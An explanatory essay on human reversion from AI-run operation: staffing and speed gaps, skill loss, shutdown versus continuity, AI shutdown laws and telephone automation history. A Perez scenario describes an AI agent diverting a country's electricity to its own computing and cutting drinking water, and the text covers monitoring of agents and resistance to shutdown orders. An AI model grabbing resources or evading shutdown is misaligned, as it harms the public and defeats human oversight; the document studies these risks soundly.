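# Can people take back work from AI once it runs at a scale and speed no human staff could match?

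## What human reversion is and why scale and speed put it in doubt

Human reversion is the return of a function from automation to people who do the work themselves. It matters most in AI-run operation, where AI systems make and carry out most of a function's routine decisions. Plans for such operation often include a promise that staff will do the work by hand if someone has to switch the AI off. That promise can be reasonable for a small plant or a single aircraft, but it becomes doubtful when the AI does far more work than the remaining staff could do, or does it faster than a person can react.

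Suppose an insurer's AI system settles a million claims a day, while a claims office of 400 people hears appeals and handles the unusual cases the system passes to them. One morning the insurer discovers that the system has been misreading a class of medical bills, and switches it off. If a trained person can settle 20 claims a day, the whole office can settle 8,000, or 0.8% of the claims that keep arriving. By evening, 992,000 are waiting.

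Under full human reversion, people would settle all million claims. Under partial reversion, they would take back only some of the work, or a reduced volume of it. For example, the 400 people might handle only claimants who are waiting for surgery or have lost a home, and leave everyone else in the queue. Fallback is a broader term for whatever keeps a function going when its normal system is gone, and it need not involve people. The insurer could return to last year's software, or to a simple rule that pays every claim under $200 and holds the rest.

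Graceful degradation means losing capacity in planned steps instead of all at once. The insurer could take the AI off medical claims first and large claims next, moving staff onto that work at each step. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped or reduced system does no further harm. A claims office that stops paying is probably in a safe state for an hour, but after a month, people who needed the money for treatment have gone without it. Being able to stop an AI system is therefore different from being able to carry on without it.

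### The scale objection

The scale objection to human reversion is that there are too few trained people to take the work back. If *V* claims arrive each day and a trained person settles *h* of them, a manual service needs *V*/*h* people. For a million claims a day at 20 per person, that is 50,000 people. The insurer has 400, so its staffing gap (the trained people a manual service would need minus those available) is 49,600. Even if better tools doubled each person's output to 40 claims a day, the gap would still be 24,600.

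In this example, each person on the payroll stands in for 125. AI developers expect ratios of that order. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that a firm with 100 employees can increasingly match the output of one with 1,000. In one of the futures it considers, 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic was describing a productivity gain, but the same ratio determines how much capacity is lost when the AI stops. A company of 100 that does the work of 10,000 keeps about 1% of its capacity, and only if all 100 can do the work by hand.

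A staffing gap based on the AI's entire output overstates what people must take back, because some of what AI does now is work that nobody would have done otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 to reduce a class of software errors. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. If the AI had stopped in March, nobody would have had to take over that job, and it would have stayed on the list of things to do someday. It is more useful to measure the staffing gap only for work that cannot be left undone.

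A staffing gap also has ordinary remedies. The insurer can hire, borrow adjusters from competitors, call people back from retirement or accept fewer claims. These may take months and money it doesn't have, but each added person narrows the gap.

### The speed objection

The speed objection is that some work runs at machine tempo, a pace at which no person can act in time, so adding people would not help. Say the same insurer also runs a payment card, and its AI has a fifth of a second to approve or refuse each purchase while the customer stands at the till. A person takes about that long just to press a button when a light comes on. More clerks could make more decisions per hour, but each purchase would still have to wait for one of them to perceive, decide and respond.

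A rough test is whether the work can wait in a queue. A legal deadline of 30 days for paying claims would make the insurer's backlog urgent, but 50,000 adjusters could meet it, so it would still be a staffing problem. The card purchase cannot wait for a person at all. One company can easily have both kinds of work, and a recovery plan that only counts staff can seem adequate while failing to cover the card purchases.

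The remedies for a reaction-time gap lie in the design of the process. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) sets them out for industrial plants. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilizing instead. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurized water reactor, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures develop more slowly, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced until they can perform them without thinking, or the machine can take some of the necessary steps and a well-practiced operator the rest.

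Speed also makes supervision harder, well before anyone tries to take the work back. Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. To let the operator check the details, the computer would have to use methods and a pace the operator can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. The card business could do this by making its customers wait, but it might lose them.

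### Enough people who no longer know the work

An organization can also have enough people and time and still fail to take work back from AI because its people have lost the skill. Suppose the insurer had kept 50,000 adjusters on the payroll to watch the AI's decisions. It would have enough staff on paper, but after ten years of watching, the older adjusters would be badly out of practice and the newer ones would never have settled a claim.

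This worry goes back to Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a plant because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, since something has usually gone wrong already, but the operator's skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has lost the fine timing of manual control may set the process swinging back and forth around its target. Operators learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge poorly if they seldom need it. They also lack a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. People running plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to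 half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practice on the real process for a short period in each shift or, where that was impossible, on a simulator. She noted that a simulator can't prepare them for faults nobody has thought of. Operators sometimes found their own solution. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

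Faster and more reliable machines have not solved the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields where technology is critical, found the original ironies still present and new ones in cloud computing. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, makes a similar point about AI: giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill, and in one field experiment students who had used a standard GPT-4 interface did worse without it than a control group. A tutoring version of the same model largely avoided the loss, so it is not inevitable. There are anecdotal hints of the same loss among professionals whose job is to understand the systems in question. One employee whom Anthropic quoted in June had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what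 I've been up to anymore".

Practice helps with lost skill but does very little for the other problems. Even with excellent training, 400 adjusters can settle only about 8,000 claims a day, and no amount of practice will let a person make a considered decision in a fifth of a second. Neglecting practice does widen the staffing gap, though. If out-of-practice adjusters settle 10 claims a day instead of 20, the manual service needs 100,000 people.

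### What an organization should keep

There are several positions on what follows from all this.

- Organizations must keep a full manual fallback and drill it, because a takeover that nobody has rehearsed may not work.
- A reduced core is enough, provided that people can carry on the smallest set of tasks that prevents serious harm.
- Another machine can be the fallback, so long as a single cause cannot disable both it and the main system.
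- People who control an AI system's goals do not need to be able to do its work by hand.
- Dependence past a certain point is itself a loss of control, whatever rights people keep on paper.

The position about goals comes closest to how AI companies describe their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is decent evidence that people direct the work, but it doesn't show whether they could do it themselves if Claude were unavailable.

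Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an organization that depends on an AI system can find it hard to stop, even with the legal authority and physical access to do so, because it has no workable alternative. They care most about whether delegation stays reversible in practice. They do not think the outcome is inevitable, and they suggest independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures to make interruption less disruptive.

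### How far AI runs real work now

The clearest figures come from AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with data on its own research and development. Claude "leads" 26% of that work and collaborates with people on more than 90% of it, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured. Its leading share had been below 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report on the same post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude itself studied how the sampled tasks were done and a separate Claude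 model graded them, so the 26% is a model's estimate of its own role.

According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Human review comes later. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. If people had spent ten seconds checking each decision in August, the job would have required more than 16,000 full-time reviewers, and the agents would have spent much of the month waiting for them.

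After examining about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, the nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Progress is uneven, though. At OpenAI, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

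These companies build AI and have good reason to use it early. Few organizations are yet AI-run throughout, and hardly any have had to take the work back. Most of the evidence on human reversion therefore comes from older automation, such as telephone exchanges, autopilots, plant control systems and trading programs. Those machines did narrower jobs, and when they failed there was often someone around who had once done the work by hand. An organization that has been AI-run since it opened will have no such person, so the older record may well make reversion look easier than it would be.

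## Being able to stop an AI system and being able to carry on without it

An organization that calls its use of AI reversible may mean that it can stop the system (shutdown capability) or that it can keep delivering the service after the system has stopped (operational capability). A hospital whose AI sets drug doses, reads scans and assigns beds might be able to switch the AI off reliably and still have no other way to do those jobs by that evening.

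### Four combinations

In the easiest case, an organization can both stop an AI system and carry on without it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites a 2022 Brazilian court order that halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Trains can run without facial recognition, so passengers could still get to work.

Sometimes people could easily do without an AI system, but nobody is in a position to stop it. For years, American courts set bail and passed sentence with the help of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges had done both without it. Critics documented the program's inaccuracy and racial skew and challenged it in court, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in 2016, with some cautions. According to Perez, no institution had the job of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing the program, so it stayed in use.

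Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the explosion or leak that the halt was meant to prevent, so engineers build a separate automatic layer that shuts the plant down in a set order. In 2017 investigators found malware designed to reprogram this layer in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down. If an AI system ran such a plant, malware had disabled the safety layer, and no operator could hold the temperature and pressure steady by hand, nobody could stop the plant safely or keep it running without the AI system.

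A promise that people can take back work from AI is hardest to keep when they can stop the system but cannot replace its service. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Officials can halt the agent, but the plants need days to recover and the population has no other supply. Such a loss of water is plausible, since a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

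Now suppose that an AI system runs the desalination plants themselves, that officials can switch it off, and that engineers suspect it is treating the water incorrectly. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it would do if nobody stopped the system, and *S* the harm done by stopping. Stopping reduces the expected harm only if *p* is greater than *S*/*H*. If the fault would cost $500 million and stopping would cost $400 million, officials should wait until they are 80% sure. If they have wells and bottled water that cut the cost of stopping to $50 million, they can act when they are only 10% sure. If stopping would cost $600 million, they should leave the system running even when they are certain of the fault.

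People also leave a stop unused for reasons other than cost. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable approach to a runway and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time. A hospital with a good fallback would still need someone willing to stop the AI system.

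### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Suppliers must build these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), an organization that uses such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think that it may present a risk even when used as instructed. But Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order a stop and when the system may restart. A hospital's AI could fully satisfy Article 14 even if the hospital had no plan for treating patients without it. Article 15(4) comes a little closer to addressing how work would continue, because it allows suppliers to use backups to make a system robust, but it doesn't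 require them to. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

California's legislature passed a broader shutdown duty in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that it could give the public a "false sense of security"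 because it targeted only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This objection concerned which models the bill covered, not the idea of a shutdown duty.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9917, would also let the government order a stop. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does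 at least $100 million of economic damage. A company that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

H.R. 9917 would also require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary would also consider requiring a graduated response, which could include moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. This is the part of the bill closest to operational capability, but the Secretary could leave it out. The section on emergency orders has no infrastructure test and requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. A company under such an order would have to tell users, where practicable, how it might affect them, but the bill would not require a user such as a hospital to prepare for those effects. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory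 Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) noted that the proposal raises continuity concerns for businesses.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In early October it was with a House subcommittee and had not become law.

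Both American bills treat disruption as a reason to hesitate before stopping an AI system. This is sensible, since correcting a billing error doesn't justify cutting off a city's power. But it means that the more a country depends on an AI system, the stronger the case against stopping it becomes. Neither bill would require hospitals and utilities to reduce that dependence.

Other rules on AI do even less. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, technical standards and AI companies' own safety frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI. Three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, one of Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. The other four mostly cut off a service or the right to use it. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The survey leaves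 out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so self-driving cars may be subject to stopping rules that Perez did not count.

Perez found that continuity law, which is meant to keep services going in an emergency, does not require an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. Perez's examples are the security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law; the cybersecurity standards of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American power grid; and the continuity handbook that US bank examiners use. These rules cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, and they rely on recovery objectives, such as a target time for getting a system running again. A bank could meet such a target by restarting the same AI in another data center. This would work after a flood, but not if the AI itself were faulty, because the restarted system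 would have the same fault. Perez wants a new duty to sustain a defined minimum of service. All three examples are American, so there may be exceptions elsewhere.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied actual incidents, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms from AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, judging some cases personally.

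In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, the AI system was not stopped. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies ordered the stop in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34.

Of the 972 incidents in which the AI system was not stopped, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop could have been put in place but had not been. Most of these lacked the legal authority to stop the system (506 cases), and the rest lacked the technology (126). For AI agents, missing technology was the more common problem, accounting for 30 of 35 cases.

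This does not mean that four out of five harmful AI systems cannot be stopped, because the database lists things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented any harm is less likely to appear in it. Recent and highly visible harms are overrepresented. The coding rules also do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident is still among the 972.

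The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. They can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or high-stakes, and changed the coding of five. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because one rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps.

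More importantly for reversibility, the models did not code what happened to the service after a stop, or whether fear of losing the service had kept anyone from stopping a system. Some of the 340 unused stops may have belonged to systems that people were afraid to switch off, but there is no way to tell how many.

### The case for each definition

On the narrow definition of reversibility, being able to shut an AI system down is enough. The argument is that stopping the system averts the worst harm, and people can rebuild a service later. If an AI system is helping someone make a biological weapon, stopping it is worth losing its other services for weeks. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, take a similar view of AI development as a whole. They want governments to build the means for a coordinated halt before they need it,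 for example by tracking AI chips and inspecting data centers. They also say the design of a halt must consider how to preserve AI's benefits and how to lift the halt once safety is assured. The narrow definition is also cheaper to meet, because an organization that kept enough staff to replace its AI completely would give up much of what it had gained by using it.

On the broad definition, an organization needs operational capability as well, because threatening to stop a system won't deter anyone if stopping it would do too much harm. Suppose the hospital finds that its AI supplier has been shipping careless updates. If the hospital can manage for a month without the system, the supplier has to take seriously a threat to suspend it. If patients would start dying within an hour of the suspension, both sides know that the hospital is bluffing. A regulator who threatens to shut down the system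 that balances a power grid has the same problem.

Stopping an AI system and rebuilding later also works only if the means of rebuilding survive the stop. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the capacity to interrupt an AI system and the capacity to recover from a catastrophe as separate quantities, but warn that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. If AI runs the power, payments and deliveries that a repair crew needs, switching it off could delay the repair.

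For an advertising system, I would expect few people to insist on the broad definition in full.

Suppose an AI auctions the ad space on a news site in the time it takes a page to load. People could never run those auctions by hand, so a strict reading of the broad definition would count the system as irreversible. If it stops, readers see blank spaces on the page and the site loses money every hour, though by the next week it can sell some of the space at a flat rate. A site that pays its reporters out of advertising could not go on like this for long, but nobody is in physical danger while the managers decide what to do, so the narrow definition is good enough here.

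The hospital is a harder case. If its AI is giving some patients ten times the right dose, staff should stop it at once, whether or not they are ready to work without it. The narrow definition rightly puts stopping first. But those patients will still need the right dose an hour later, and switching off the AI does not provide it. Someone outside the hospital may also stop the AI when the hospital has done nothing wrong, as could have happened when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all its users in June 2026. Still, the hospital does not need full operational capability on the first day, because it can postpone hip replacements and send some ambulances elsewhere.

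### A graded definition

Because neither definition fits both cases, it is more useful to treat reversibility as a series of four grades:

- **Stop:** the AI takes no further action.
- **Reach a safe state:** the system does no further harm.
- **Sustain an essential core:** the smallest set of tasks that must continue to prevent serious harm goes on without the AI.
- **Restore full service by other means:** people, older software or a different AI system take over the rest.

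Each grade needs a time limit, because almost any service could be rebuilt eventually and would otherwise count as reversible. Each grade also needs to state how much disruption is acceptable, so that managers don't have to work out during a fault how many operations they may cancel. The figures below are invented, but they show how different the answers can be for the two systems.

| Grade | Hospital | Advertising system |
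|---|---|---|
| Stop | Within 1 minute; staff lose the AI's help in the middle of tasks | Within 10 minutes; some ads already sold never appear |
| Reach a safe state | Within 15 minutes; nurses leave other work to check every infusion pump | As soon as the system stops; pages have blank spaces |
| Sustain an essential core | Within 1 hour, for up to 30 days; routine surgery waits | None needed |
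| Restore full service by other means | Within 30 days; overtime and a more expensive supplier | Within 90 days; lower revenue |

Even the first grade can be hard to reach when the AI is an agent that runs across several companies' machines. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, from the model itself to the power supply, and none of them is enough alone. If the supplier stops the model, other programs may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If a cloud company shuts down one server, the agent's program can start again on another. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall messages or payments it has already sent. The hospital would therefore need to check each place before it could call the system stopped, and it would need to check who was giving the order. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files after a stranger, who had changed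 his display name to match the owner's, told it to.

A safe state may not last, as with the insurer that stops paying claims, so the essential core has to be running before the safe state ends. The core then has to last until full service returns. If the hospital can hold a safe state for one hour but needs six to get its essential core running, it has a five-hour gap, and it should find that out before it hands the work to an AI.

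## Telephone exchanges and stock clerks: work that outgrew its staff

For the first forty years of the American telephone, operators connected nearly every call by hand. By 1965 machines connected most calls, and the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, had less than a fifth of the operators it would have needed to go back to connecting calls by hand.

### How a manual exchange connected a call

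A telephone exchange is a building where the lines from nearby telephones meet. Without one, every pair of telephones would need its own wire, so ten telephones would need 45. AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965), a talk to the company's directors, explained that with a switchboard in the middle, ten telephones need only ten wires.

When a customer wanted to make a call, a lamp lit on the switchboard. An operator plugged a cord into the socket for that customer's line and asked for the number. If the number belonged to the same exchange, she could plug the other end of the cord into that line's socket and ring the telephone. Each line had sockets at many points along the board, so any operator could reach any line in the exchange.

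A single exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, so a large city needed several. When a customer called someone on another exchange, the "A" operator who answered passed the call along a connecting line to a "B" operator there, who rang the destination. Some calls also needed a "tandem" operator between the two. A 1912 parliamentary report held by the National Library of New Zealand noted that manual exchanges would need extra boards and staff to work with one another, and that this would also slow down the A operators.

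The work per call therefore grew with the city. If a city has *k* exchanges of equal size and people call one another at random, the share of calls that need a second operator is 1 − 1/*k*. That is zero with one exchange, half with two and 90% with ten. People call their neighbors more than strangers, so the real share would have been lower.

The economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, put more weight on the number of possible connections. *Q* subscribers form *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 pairs, so 45,000 subscribers form more than a billion. Their model assumes that the cost of manual service grows with the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. This probably overstates the problem, because most pairs never call each other. In their table of census figures, telephone companies had 15.5 employees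 per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, when operators still connected almost all calls by hand. Manual service may well have become harder in the biggest cities, but across the country companies were handling more calls per worker.

### What dial switching replaced

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to Price (2019). Each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until a circuit reached the right line. Callers now dialed the number instead of giving it to an operator, who would have plugged in the connection by hand.

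Dial service replaced operators on local calls first. Operators still handled long-distance calls, each of which took seven operators about ten minutes to connect before the mid-1920s. They also looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and helped confused customers.

AT&T did not open its first dial exchange until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it converted its last manual one, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. The delay was partly technical. Early trials showed no real savings over operators, and the company's engineers needed about another decade to match the operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 the engineers recommended dial for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

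Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the rest of the delay to how many other activities depended on the operator. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets from which the company prepared bills. Customers were used to asking for an exchange by name, and a dial with only numbers didn't allow that, so AT&T put letters beside the digits. It also had to replace telephones and directories, retrain customers, hire mechanics and sometimes put up new buildings. Even then, dial was worthwhile mainly in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, but only 7% of those outside the top 500 did.

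These ties would also have made dial hard to reverse. An exchange returning to manual service would have needed operators, switchboards and a way to write bills again. The changeover to dial took minutes, but preparing for it usually took two or three years, and nobody was making similar preparations to go back.

### What became of the operators

*Answering the Call of Automation*, a separate study by Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), examined how mechanization affected switchboard operators and the women who might later have taken those jobs. The researchers collected dates of dial conversions from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and combined them with complete US census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample was 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Cities of this size usually converted all at once, so the researchers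 could compare each one before and after conversion, and with cities that still had manual service. The timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50–80%. Young women who entered the job market later were no less likely to have work, because more of them became typists, secretaries or food service workers. The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose surnames had changed at marriage, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighborhoods. Ten years later, operators from cities that had converted were less likely to be working, and those who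 were working were more likely to have lower-paid jobs.

This is strong evidence about local labor markets because it covers many cities and uses a sensible comparison group. It also bears on whether the telephone companies could have gone back to manual switching. Ten years after a conversion, many former operators had left the workforce or were doing other work, and far fewer young people were becoming operators.

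Even so, there were more operators in 1950 than in 1920. The census counted about 135,000 in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. By 1950 the Bell System alone had more than 342,000, according to SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone*. Americans were making so many more calls that the company needed extra operators for the work machines could not yet do.

Operators at private switchboards, in places such as hotels, hospitals and office buildings, are much harder to count. SPARK Museum puts them at another million in 1950. But Time's *Automation*, from 1955, quotes the chairman of U.S. Steel as saying that the number of American operators rose by 159,000, or 79%, between 1940 and 1950, which implies a total of only about 360,000. The census had found 41,000 operators outside the telephone industry in 1940. The museum's million is hard to reconcile with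 these figures unless it includes receptionists and clerks who ran a switchboard as part of another job.

### Would every woman have become an operator?

In an internal AT&T memo of May 23, 1930, W. M. Orbach forecast that if growth continued, within a few years the company would need most of the young women in American cities as operators. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the memo in their study of why automation took so long. It is the earliest known source for anything like the popular story that someone at the telephone company calculated that every woman in America would have to become an operator if calls kept increasing. That story has no known original and is best treated as lore.

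Both versions can be tested with a formula for the staff that any manual service needs:

*staff on duty = peak jobs per hour × hours per job ÷ share of time usable*

The result then has to be multiplied to cover every shift. The formula uses the peak workload because callers will not wait for a quieter hour to be connected. The average is enough for work that can wait in a queue, such as the insurer's claims.

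A 1947 Women's Bureau report put an A operator's pace at 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times. For B operators, AT&T's 1965 talk gave 250 to 300 an hour, but the Women's Bureau gave 800 to 1,000. If the A operator handles 200 an hour and the B operator 300, a call across town takes 18 seconds of the A operator's time and 12 of the B operator's, or 120 connections per operator-hour. As a rough check, an account on the historical photo site Shorpy says 72 operators at the US Capitol handled 63,000 calls in a day, which is about 109 an hour each over an eight-hour shift, and members of Congress sometimes had to wait for an answer.

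Americans made 24.6 billion calls in 1922, or about 67.5 million a day. Suppose a tenth of them came in the busiest hour, operators could spend 80% of their time on calls, and the companies needed two people on the payroll for each one on duty at the peak. Then:

- 6.75 million calls in the peak hour ÷ 120 = about 56,000 operators connecting calls
- 56,000 ÷ 0.8 = about 70,000 on duty
- 70,000 × 2 = about 140,000 on the payroll

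The 1920 census counted 135,000 operators, so the formula's estimate is at least about the right size, though other assumptions could give the same answer. The formula works out to one operator for every 480 calls a day.

Orbach's forecast fails this test by a wide margin. In 1930 there were about 7.1 million white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. The telephone companies would have needed about 1.7 billion calls a day to employ even half of them, and in 1927 Americans were making about 87 million a day.

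The memo's phrase "most of the young women in American cities" was a large exaggeration, but a manager hiring operators in a fast-growing city could reasonably have worried about running out of candidates. Internal AT&T memos describe operator turnover of up to 40% a year. At that rate, a workforce of 182,000 needs about 73,000 recruits annually, which was roughly a tenth of the white, American-born women who turned 18 each year. Much of the shortage came from AT&T's own rules. The company wanted high school graduates with good eyesight and pleasant voices who lived at home or with close relatives, and it did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

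The forecast about every woman is even further off. In its 1965 talk, AT&T estimated that it would have needed about a million operators if every connection were still made by hand, with as many operators per telephone as in 1919. That is about 4% of the roughly 26 million working women in the United States at the time. If each manual call had come to take twice as much work as the network grew, the share would have been 8%. AT&T said the forecast could never have come true for a simpler reason, which was that customers would not have paid what the service cost.

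### When manual service becomes impossible

The same formula can show at what point manual service goes from expensive to impossible. Suppose a country has 200 million people, 80 million of whom work, and each operator still handles 480 calls a day.

| Calls per person per day | Operators needed | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the US rate in 1937) | 290,000 | 0.4% |
| 2.4 | 1 million | 1.25% |
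| 10 | 4.2 million | 5% |
| 192 | 80 million | 100% |

At ten calls per person per day, manual service would be very expensive but possible. If operators earned $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, each call would cost about 24 cents in wages, or $2.40 per person per day. At 192 calls, every worker in the country would have to be at a switchboard. The practical limit would be much lower, since people are also needed to grow food and repair the lines, but it has no exact value. If each call took twice as much work, these limits would be halved.

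People do not make 192 telephone calls a day, so the country could probably always have switched ordinary calls by hand, but manual service became too expensive to sell. Computer networks could not be run this way. By the same formula, switching 480 connections per person per day would take the entire population, and a modern smartphone can exceed that number in the background. Those connections also have to be made at machine speed.

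Even a service that is affordable in principle can be impossible to restore quickly. Bell had about 175,000 operators in 1965. If all its automatic switches had failed, it would have needed around 825,000 more, and many of its existing operators handled only long-distance calls or inquiries. Local manual switchboards had almost disappeared by then, so new recruits would have had few to work at. Building the boards and training the staff might have taken years, although wartime mobilization shows that a workforce can grow fast when a country gives it priority.

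### Cutting the work to fit the clerks

Wall Street had a similar problem in the late 1960s but dealt with it differently. When investors sold shares, brokerage clerks had to record the sale, find the paper certificates and get them to the buyer's broker, often by messenger. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 6 million shares a day in 1965 to about 13 million in 1968, and the clerks could not keep up. They lost certificates, made errors and missed delivery dates. New clerks took time to learn the job, and many soon left.

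The exchanges responded by cutting trading hours. They had already tried closing early, and from June 1968 until the end of the year they also closed on most Wednesdays so that clerks could work through the backlog. If a firm's clerks work five days while the market opens for four, they have 25% more time for each trading day. The gain is smaller if investors place their Wednesday orders on Thursday.

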